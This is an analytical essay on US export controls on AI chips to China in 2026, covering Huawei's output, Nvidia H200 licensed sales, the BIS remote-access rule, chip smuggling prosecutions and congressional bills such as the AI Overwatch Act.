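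In September 2026 Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two chips and brought the training version forward by three quarters, which would mean early 2027, counting from the original date. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), the company also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Peddie added that a datasheet had yet to confirm some of the numbers.

Estimates of output are rough. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported, from people familiar with the plan, that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. On paper that is worth:

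600,000 × 12,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 485,000 H200s

Huawei's planned output is equivalent to about 360,000 at the performance DeepSeek measured. CNAS expected all Chinese manufacturers to produce the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026, and the Institute for Progress's forecast implied about 250,000. Either those forecasters doubted that Huawei would meet its plan, or they expected very little from its rivals, of which Cambricon is the strongest. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators.

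Limited access to manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds back China's chip production. SMIC, the Shanghai company that manufactures Huawei's chips, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced processes, so it prints fine circuits in more steps and with more waste. The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. In November 2026, no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

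The memory shortage appears to be serious. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that in early December Huawei presented the Ascend 960DT to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own HBM, which American rules are designed to keep from them. Huawei's researchers plan to present a conference paper in February on a custom memory stack with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the latest standard, but the paper would not show that Huawei can mass-produce it.

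### Does an H200 replace a Huawei chip?

Whether American sales hurt Huawei depends on whether it has chips left to sell. In simplified form:

Chinese manufacturers' sales = min(C, D − A)

C is what Chinese manufacturers can produce in a year, D is Chinese companies' total demand, and A is the number of American chips those companies receive, all measured in H200s. As long as D − A is larger than C, Chinese manufacturers sell everything they make, and another H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing their sales.

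If real demand was one million H200s (about half of what Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January 2026) and Chinese production matched CNAS's figure of 390,000, Chinese manufacturers would lose no sales until American deliveries passed 610,000. Nvidia probably sold about 100,000. Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand, which is consistent with this calculation.

Larger sales could change the result. The Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved by May were equal to about 975,000 H200s. If all of them had arrived, Chinese manufacturers would have lost most of their market if demand were equal to one million H200s, but none of it if demand were equal to two million. Sacks's argument is therefore strongest for the large sales that opponents of the policy fear most, and it barely applies to the small sales that took place.

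The formula ignores the higher prices Huawei can charge during a shortage, and it treats capacity as fixed. Huang would dispute that capacity is fixed. According to a summary of the April interview titled *Jensen Huang* (2026), he thinks that shortages of memory, packaging and manufacturing capacity last two or three years and that demand solves them. If so, selling H200s now could discourage Chinese suppliers from building new factories, even if Huawei loses no sales this year. This is a better argument than the one about current revenue, but more demand won't get SMIC the machines it is barred from buying, and Chinese suppliers can already count on future orders because Beijing reserves part of the market for them and limits imports in the rest.

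### How much of the market does Nvidia still have?

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). This was nearly true of legal sales of new AI chips at the time, but not a year later, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in one quarter.

Based on the figures above, Nvidia's roughly 100,000 H200s would provide 20% to 29% of the new computing power sold in China in 2026, depending on which forecast of Chinese output is right. This estimate leaves out AMD's chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Nvidia's share by number of chips would be lower, because most Chinese accelerators are weaker than the H200.

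Other estimates put Chinese manufacturers further ahead. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect them to supply nine-tenths of the AI accelerators sold in China. The Huawei executive Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei relied on its own figures and acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share was hard to collect. Xu is probably right, but Beijing had kept almost all H200s out until the summer, so the sales are weak evidence of which chips buyers would choose.

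American chips still account for much more of what Chinese companies already use. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designs provide about half of the AI computing power inside China, but only about a third when the chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad are included.

### Does the software keep developers with Nvidia?

Chinese cloud companies bought the H20 despite its slow arithmetic and placed huge orders for the H200, which is good evidence that developers there depend on Nvidia's software. Four years after the first US rule, Huawei had still not reached its goal of running every AI model on Ascend chips, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

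But selling more older chips may not strengthen this dependence much. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies already use the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s in foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's. Another 100,000 H200s would add about 5%. Developers with access to that many Nvidia chips have reason to keep writing for CUDA whether or not the new ones arrive.

Patel also asked why a model like DeepSeek's, which can already run on any accelerator, would stop being able to. Huang replied that DeepSeek might optimise a future model for Huawei's architecture, which would put the United States at a disadvantage (*dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript*, 2026). This worry is reasonable, since a model that runs on several chips can still run much faster on one of them. But a small supply of H200s is unlikely to prevent that optimisation if Beijing wants Chinese developers to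 favour Chinese hardware and makes them justify every Nvidia chip they buy.

### Does Nvidia need the money?

The claim about research funding is the weakest. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier, even though it had sold almost no AI chips to China for most of that year. Licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2% of the company's total revenue.

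A fully open Chinese market would be worth more. Two million H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each would bring in $54 billion, or about 12% of Nvidia's current annualized revenue. The net gain would be smaller, because some of the factory capacity for those chips would otherwise serve other customers. As for Trump's claim about manufacturing, TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

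Huang and other critics of the controls say the United States created a market for Huawei by forcing Nvidia out. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and unfamiliar software. The controls gave them a reason, and Huawei gained customers it might never have won in open competition.

The other view is that Beijing would have built the industry anyway and buys American chips only to cover shortages. China set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, and Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the first AI chip rule. According to *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026), Patel compared chips with Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhone, arguing that selling those products in China had not locked buyers in. Chinese companies became strong competitors in both markets without the help of an American export ban.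 The comparison is good evidence of how Chinese industry develops under open trade, but weaker evidence about software lock-in, because drivers don't have to rewrite code when they change cars.

Beijing's conduct since July 2025 seems to favour the second view. After Washington reopened sales of Nvidia chips, Beijing blocked purchases twice and then allowed limited numbers to companies that could show they needed them. If the controls were the main reason for buying Chinese chips, purchases from Nvidia should have recovered. However, the controls may have caused Beijing's resistance. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July, which gave Beijing good reason not to depend on the next offer, even if it would have been content to keep buying in 2021.

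Company records from before 2025 would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the controls drove the change, the records should show Alibaba and Tencent starting to spend heavily on moving their software to Chinese chips after August 2022, then cutting back in 2024, when H20s were plentiful. If state policy drove it, that spending should follow Beijing's instructions and subsidies more closely than the supply of Nvidia chips.

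Beijing's import permits will provide another test in 2027. If Beijing is using American chips only to fill a gap, it should allow more of them while Huawei is short of memory, and fewer as the Ascend 960 becomes available. If it keeps them out even during a severe shortage, it must value independence from American suppliers more than the lost computing power. Washington would then find it hard to slow China's chip industry by offering to sell older chips, whatever originally spurred that industry's growth.

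## Can Chinese companies still use chips above the line?

A licence requirement controls where a chip can be shipped, but a company can use a chip remotely from almost anywhere. BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence to send Nvidia's B300 to Shanghai, but until November 2026 an engineer in Shanghai could legally train a model on B300s in Malaysia or Norway. Smugglers have also brought barred chips into China. ChinaTalk estimates that rented and smuggled chips together provide about 52% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies use. The roughly 100,000 H200s that Nvidia probably sold under licence would add about 4%.

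### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Renting chips was legal because BIS interpreted its regulations as not covering the supply of computing power over a network. It took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results. After the first AI chip rule, the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

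Individual deals make ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing power, about a million H100-equivalents, believable. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025 (Morales, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026). According to Financial Times reporting summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), Nscale now has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, and Tencent is due to use 6,000 GB300s (B300s packaged with an Nvidia central processor) in Indonesia.

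If each GB300 is counted as one B300, the chips in Tencent's Indonesian lease have about the same combined arithmetic speed as 21,000 H200s. Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 H200s by August, so the lease would be about twice as useful to it for training as those deliveries.

Much of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. A New York Times analysis, summarised by Faisal (2026) in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, covered 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese customers or some Chinese ownership had built at least 29 of them. American banks, hedge funds and pension funds had legally put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with such ties. The analysis can't confirm ChinaTalk's estimate because it counts data centres rather than chips, but it shows that rental had become an industry by 2026.

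AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that in early November several Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad, because they feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a Megaspeed executive would bring new restrictions. BIS announced its rule on 16 November.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS reviews licence applications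 case by case.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up over the chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

12,000,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 210 B300s

BIS had used the same unit in the AI Diffusion Rule, where a quota of 790 million TPP equalled roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, almost exactly the TPP of an H100 or H200.

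The threshold is low by industry standards. In eight-chip servers, 760 H200s draw about one megawatt before cooling. DeepSeek trained V3 in 57 days on 2,048 chips with the same 8-bit speed as the H200, so 760 H200s would have needed about five months. Frontier training runs have grown much larger since. ByteDance's B200s in Norway come to about six times the threshold, and Tencent's GB300s in Indonesia to about 28 times.

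Data centres count together if their operator links them to share work as a single system. Unlinked sites each get their own allowance, so the rule limits the size of a cluster more than how much a Chinese company can rent in total. A small developer that needs a few hundred chips can keep renting them.

BIS also covered changes of use. If an operator in Norway buys chips for European customers and later rents them to Tencent above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

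The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption matters a good deal to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations. It may also be hard to police, since chips used to rank videos can usually train a language model too.

The licence policy is now looser for renting the best chips than for buying them:

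| What a Chinese company does | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys for its own site in mainland China | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |
| Buys for its own site in Norway | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Rents above the threshold from another company in Norway | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |
| Rents below the threshold in Norway | No remote-access licence | No remote-access licence |

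One reasonable argument for treating rental more leniently is that an operator outside China can cut a customer off, and Washington can press the operator by withholding its next chips. Neither is possible once the hardware is in a Chinese company's own building. But a model trained on rented B300s is just as capable as one trained on B300s the company owns, and BIS said it was worried about models.

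### Five countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS wrote that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if suppliers meet their reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only this country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that wants chips to serve Alibaba above the threshold is still subject to the remote-access control.

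In the same document, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country quotas and a separate control on the weights of advanced AI models. It kept the provision that applies US controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sent. Without that provision, many of the new requirements might not apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a third country.

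Sacks had objected that the Diffusion Rule would block legitimate sales. With the new rule, the administration accepted that some legitimate sales would be blocked, though for five named countries rather than about 120.

### Objections to the rule

Lawyers have focused on the rule's claims about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has an obvious defence. BIS may have recognised this difficulty, because it warns existing operators who miss the 90-day deadline only that they "may face future export restrictions". That would deter a company that needs Rubin chips next year much more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

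BIS issued the rule without first inviting comments, citing its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. That leaves BIS about four weeks to make any changes to the threshold or the test for linked sites before the February deadline. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both.

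*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to act. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau probably made the statement because of a quarrel inside the administration. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS will still have to decide licence applications under the rule.

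Other critics think existing law is too narrow. The rule controls shipments of chips to data centres abroad, so it presumably doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since nothing is exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access itself (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026).

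Data-centre companies in Southeast Asia are worried about losing their customers. An industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) said the region could not use all the computing power it was building if China could not buy it. According to the same article, lenders have delayed loans to one company that has a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients.

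### The first weeks

Within days, some data centres across Asia were trying to sell capacity meant for Chinese companies to American buyers, according to the head of Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing power. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November on the company's index, Stan reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier after this 7% drop, some of which may have come before the announcement. So far the market seems able to absorb the lost Chinese demand.

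Governments and suppliers reacted more sharply. Malaysia told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply. Nvidia told partners such as Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily stop server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a senior industry figure who spoke to Yicai. The share prices of Bitdeer and several similar companies have more than halved since late September, Faisal reports.

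Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the restrictions would limit Chinese companies' access to advanced computing power and slow their next models. A company has little to gain from telling shareholders this if it isn't true. Still, the effect depends on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS hasn't had time to decide many applications.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

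Estimates of smuggling are much less certain than estimates of rental. ChinaTalk's central figure for smuggled chips is the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s, but the high end of its range is seven times the low end, compared with three times for rental. Even the low end is nearly twice the number of H200s that Nvidia probably sold under licence.

Prosecutions give a partial check. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and others with diverting Nvidia technology to China. On 8 December it added Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant in an indictment that replaced the original. Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial and that the department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives.

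Prosecutors put the value of the servers at around $2.5 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia earned almost the same amount, $2.4 billion, from its licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, which is an assumption, the alleged scheme involved:

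$2.5 billion ÷ $40,000 ≈ 62,500 chips

If those were all H100s or H200s, they would make up about 14% of ChinaTalk's central estimate. One alleged scheme of that size makes a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible, but it doesn't narrow the range, because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect. The charges also haven't been proved yet.

Some of the chips have reached buyers the controls were meant to exclude. Records show that blacklisted Chinese universities obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, 2026).

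### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, involves both gaps. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal, but US officials suspect it of also passing chips to China illegally. The new indictment alleges that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for.

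The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted by ABC News. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead. In November 2026, Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

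Published figures for Megaspeed's business measure different things, and none of them is an estimate of smuggling:

- The New York Times reported that the company had spent over $4 billion on Nvidia chips in the space of several years. Alibaba, its main customer, also helped to finance it.
- Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, which may include orders that nobody delivered.
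- Bloomberg found $787 million of imports after Nvidia says it cut the company off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

Megaspeed could have bought the chips from server makers or other companies, so the last figure does not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. But it suggests that a chipmaker's refusal to sell is a weak safeguard once its chips are widely available. In late November Nvidia said it would require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are.

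Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes a December 2025 statement, which the company still stands by, saying that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence" of illicit transfers. Nvidia said in November that the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Both replies came before the new indictment. Prosecutors also allege that the wider scheme deceived American inspectors, and if they are right, clean inspections are weaker evidence for Megaspeed's denial. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

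### Do legal sales replace the other routes?

Selling H200s to Chinese companies might seem to give them little if they can already rent or smuggle better chips. Legal sales might even reduce smuggling, because a company that can buy an H200 openly, with a warranty, has less reason to pay a smuggler. Tang and Tran disagree, arguing that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. They also call remote access the "path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

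The record so far favours Tang and Tran. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 and later bought about 1.5 million H20s, yet smugglers brought in hundreds of thousands of chips over roughly the same period. Legal sales didn't end smuggling, though there might have been more of it without them. Demand for the H200 also far exceeded supply in 2026. As long as companies can't get all the chips they want, a buyer who receives 10,000 H200s has no reason to give up a rented cluster or turn down other chips.

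Also, most of the rented chips in the known deals are Blackwells, which the January policy does not make available. A B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, according to Stan, or $425,000 for each of its eight chips and that chip's share of the rest of the server. The same money would buy almost 16 H200s at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each. Together they would have more than four times the arithmetic speed of one B300, but the price would not include servers. Some buyers may pay so much because they want Blackwell's newer features, and others because they can't get H200s, most of which Beijing has kept out. If Beijing admits many more H200s in 2027 and the grey-market price of Hopper chips falls sharply, that would be good evidence that legal sales replace smuggling.

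The remote-access rule could reduce the computing power that Chinese companies rent. On ChinaTalk's central estimate, a 10% cut would remove about as much as they gained from all the H200s that Nvidia probably sold them. If BIS refuses most of the new licences, any H200s the companies then receive will partly replace rented chips instead of adding to them. By May BIS had approved about 480,000 more H200s than Nvidia appears to have sold. If Nvidia resumed sales and Beijing let the chips in, those extra chips could replace nearly half of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

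## How far do Republicans and Democrats agree?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have broadly agreed since 2022 that China should not get Nvidia's newest chips, but they have agreed less consistently about older and weaker ones. In 2025, leading members of both parties opposed selling China the H20. In January 2026, when selling the H200 was already a Republican president's policy, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted down a statement that selling it endangers American security.

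### Before there were bills to vote on

Congress passed no law under Biden that set a performance threshold for AI chips. It had given BIS its powers in 2018 and left officials to decide where to draw the line. The best evidence that the parties agreed in those years is therefore that Trump's officials kept Biden's performance thresholds and that their January 2026 rule still put Blackwell under a presumption of denial. The dispute over weaker chips was mostly within the Biden administration, and Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead never settled it.

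In January 2025 the leaders of the House Select Committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, jointly asked the new administration to consider controlling the H20, a weaker chip. Both objected when Trump allowed its export in July, but in separate letters and for different reasons. Moolenaar would still have allowed some weaker chips, while Krishnamoorthi, writing with Gregory Meeks, objected to linking the decision to trade talks.

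These letters show that senior members of the relevant committees agreed about the H20. They are weaker evidence about the parties as a whole, because signing a letter is easy and doesn't bind anyone.

### American buyers first, or no H200s at all

The GAIN AI Act, whose main sponsor was Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was meant to let American companies buy advanced chips before any went to China. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final law. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that the provision had supporters in both parties and that Nvidia opposed it.

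Banks also introduced a separate version in November 2025. It covered data-centre chips that fell under existing control-list categories or exceeded numerical thresholds, according to a summary in congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. A senator could support that bill and still be content with H200 sales to China once American customers had enough chips, so its bipartisan support doesn't show that both parties wanted to keep older chips out.

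The SAFE Chips Act was a much better test of how far the parties agree. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced it in early December 2025, days before Trump announced the H200 sales. It would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences for 30 months for any chip better than those China could already get. The H20 was the limit at the time, so the bill would have blocked the H200. Later that month Meeks introduced a bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips, and he counted the H200 among them.

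| Bill | Effect on sales to China | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | American buyers come first; no ban | The Senate passed it in a defence bill; negotiators removed it |
| SAFE Chips Act (December 2025) | No licences above the H20's level for 30 months | Not among the three chip bills in the 2027 defence bill |
| Meeks's bill (December 2025) | Ban that includes the H200 | Still awaiting a committee vote in January 2026 |
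| AI Overwatch Act (December 2025, then revised) | Notice to Congress for the H20 and above; later also a ban on Blackwell-class chips | A version is in the 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act (2025) | Security features on controlled chips; no new performance line | A version is in the 2027 defence bill |

The Chip Security Act could win votes from both sides of the argument over older chips: those who want to sell more chips abroad and those who want to stop diversion. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, drafted an amendment along these lines in August 2025. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would require a security mechanism on covered chips within a year of becoming law. It presents the mechanisms as a way to detect smuggling and as a reason to allow "increased flexibility in export controls".

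### The Overwatch Act's two lines

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump's H200 announcement. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists six original cosponsors, all Republicans.

The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), had one tier of chips. It repeated BIS's existing thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and added three for bandwidth. A data-centre chip would be covered if it reached any of these:

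memory bandwidth ≥ 1,400 GB/s

interconnect bandwidth ≥ 1,100 GB/s

memory bandwidth + interconnect bandwidth ≥ 1,700 GB/s

The H20 falls below all the arithmetic thresholds, as Nvidia intended, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s is nearly three times the memory bandwidth limit, so the line was well below the H20. The L20, with 864 GB/s, would probably have stayed below the limit.

Chips that reached the line would not have been permanently banned. BIS would have had to send Congress each licence application at least 30 days before approving it, and Congress could have stopped the sale with a joint resolution. That power was limited, because Congress would have had only 30 days to act, and a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

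The certifications were a much bigger obstacle. BIS would have had to certify that American buyers could get all the chips and high-bandwidth memory they wanted, which would have been hard to do honestly during the 2026 memory shortage. It would also have had to certify that the sale would not harm America's advantage over China in installed computing power. Almost any large sale would fail that test if officials read it literally. On the Atlantic Council's estimates, the United States has about 5.3 times China's computing power. Adding 500,000 H200s to ChinaTalk's estimate for China would change the ratio to:

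5.3 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 4.5

The first text came close to blocking older chips without naming them. It would also have cancelled existing licences and required BIS to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chips.

Mast's committee revised the bill in January 2026 and added a second tier, of "restricted" chips that BIS could not license for China at all. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a later version with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, shows where that second line went. A chip is restricted if it meets any of these conditions:

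- its TPP is 21,000 or more;
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more;
- it first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and reaches any of the TPP and density thresholds in the lower tier.

The H200 passes, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19.4.

| Chip | Notice to Congress before a licence? | Ban? |
|---|---|---|
| L20 | Probably not | No |
| H20 | Yes | No |
| H200 | Yes | No |
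| AMD MI325X | Yes | No |
| B200 | – | Yes |
| Half a B200, launched after 1 January 2026 | – | Yes |

Mast's committee kept the lower threshold, at the H20's level, and added a higher one at Blackwell's. Accounts of a "Blackwell ban" describe the higher threshold. The lower one matters more for older chips, because its conditions determine whether BIS can license H200 exports.

The higher line also matches the administration's policy. BIS's January rule allows case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000, and the ban begins at the same number. Roll Call reports that Mast said he based his revision partly on "technical assistance" from the administration.

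The third condition would make a chip's age a legal criterion. An H200 would be eligible for a licence, while a new chip with the A100's TPP, less than a third of the H200's, would be banned. The condition would also rule out the reduced Blackwell that Trump suggested in August 2025, unless its arithmetic was as slow as the H20's. A new chip like the H20, with slow arithmetic and fast memory, could still get a licence because the ban doesn't depend on memory bandwidth, although the notice requirement does.

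### What the 42–2 vote measured

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". Two Republicans, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, voted no without explaining why at the meeting. A third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted "present" after asking for changes.

This is strong evidence that both parties wanted to keep Blackwell out of China and to give Congress a role in decisions about older chips. It doesn't show that they agreed about selling the H200. Meeks said he wished the bill had banned the H200 outright, but he supported it because it would delay those sales and let Congress review them. A Republican who accepted the president's policy could also vote for the bill because it left the H200 eligible for a licence.

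Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, then proposed adding a nonbinding statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security. The committee rejected it on party lines, with Mast arguing that it ignored the security conditions in the bill.

Mast opposed the H200 sales, so his vote against Amo's statement doesn't mean he thought they were safe. When David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attacked the bill on social media, Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell the chip, but "I advise the opposite". Republicans on the committee were willing to restrict the president's future decisions, though they would not condemn his decision to allow the H200 sales.

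### The case for leaving the decision to the president

Sacks had shared a post arguing that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and said this was correct. The post also blamed the bill on former Obama and Biden staff and Republican opponents of Trump. That described the bill's support poorly, since 15 other Republicans had by then joined its sponsor, Mast.

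A better argument for presidential discretion is that the right threshold changes as chips improve, and BIS has revised its criteria repeatedly since 2022. Under the Senate text, BIS could not change the bill's thresholds until two years after delivering a strategy on AI competition with China, and it would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee. Issa raised a related objection at the January meeting, saying that "Congress is not a good regulator". He worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would hold up production, and suggested moving it to the beginning.

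A president may also want to use chip sales in trade negotiations. Lutnick linked the July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales to an agreement on rare-earth magnets, and a legal ban on Blackwell sales would take the most valuable chips out of any similar deal. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi would see that as an advantage, because they don't think export controls belong in trade talks.

Sacks's argument has a weakness, though, because the Overwatch texts do very little to limit a president who wants to be stricter. BIS could still refuse any licence for an H20 or H200, so with respect to China the bill removes only the discretion to allow more sales. The main limit on a stricter president concerns "trusted" American companies, which could take controlled chips to most countries outside China without a licence if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and met security standards.

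This is why the sharpest disagreement has been between Congress and the White House rather than between the parties. Mast, Banks and Moolenaar were all Republicans trying to constrain an administration they otherwise supported. The administration has also been divided, as its internal dispute over the remote-access rule showed. Until the 2027 defence bill, Republican opposition in Congress had produced no law that stopped a sale.

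### Lobbying by Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and negotiators dropped it. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, warned that Nvidia's profits might override national security.

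This time the provisions survived, but in a milder form. The earlier Senate text had no end date for the Blackwell ban, whereas by July Banks was describing an 18-month ban. The companies may have contributed to the change, though it could equally have come from the White House or from senators seeking more votes.

Some Republicans suspected that opposition to the bill was partly artificial. At the January meeting, Huizenga alleged that people were "literally being paid" to oppose it. Roll Call's account gives no evidence for this and does not connect the alleged payments to Nvidia.

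### Huang before the Senate

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, two days after House lawmakers questioned him for more than 11 hours. He had stepped down briefly as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but was back in the job by the Senate hearing. The scandal made export controls a much more prominent issue.

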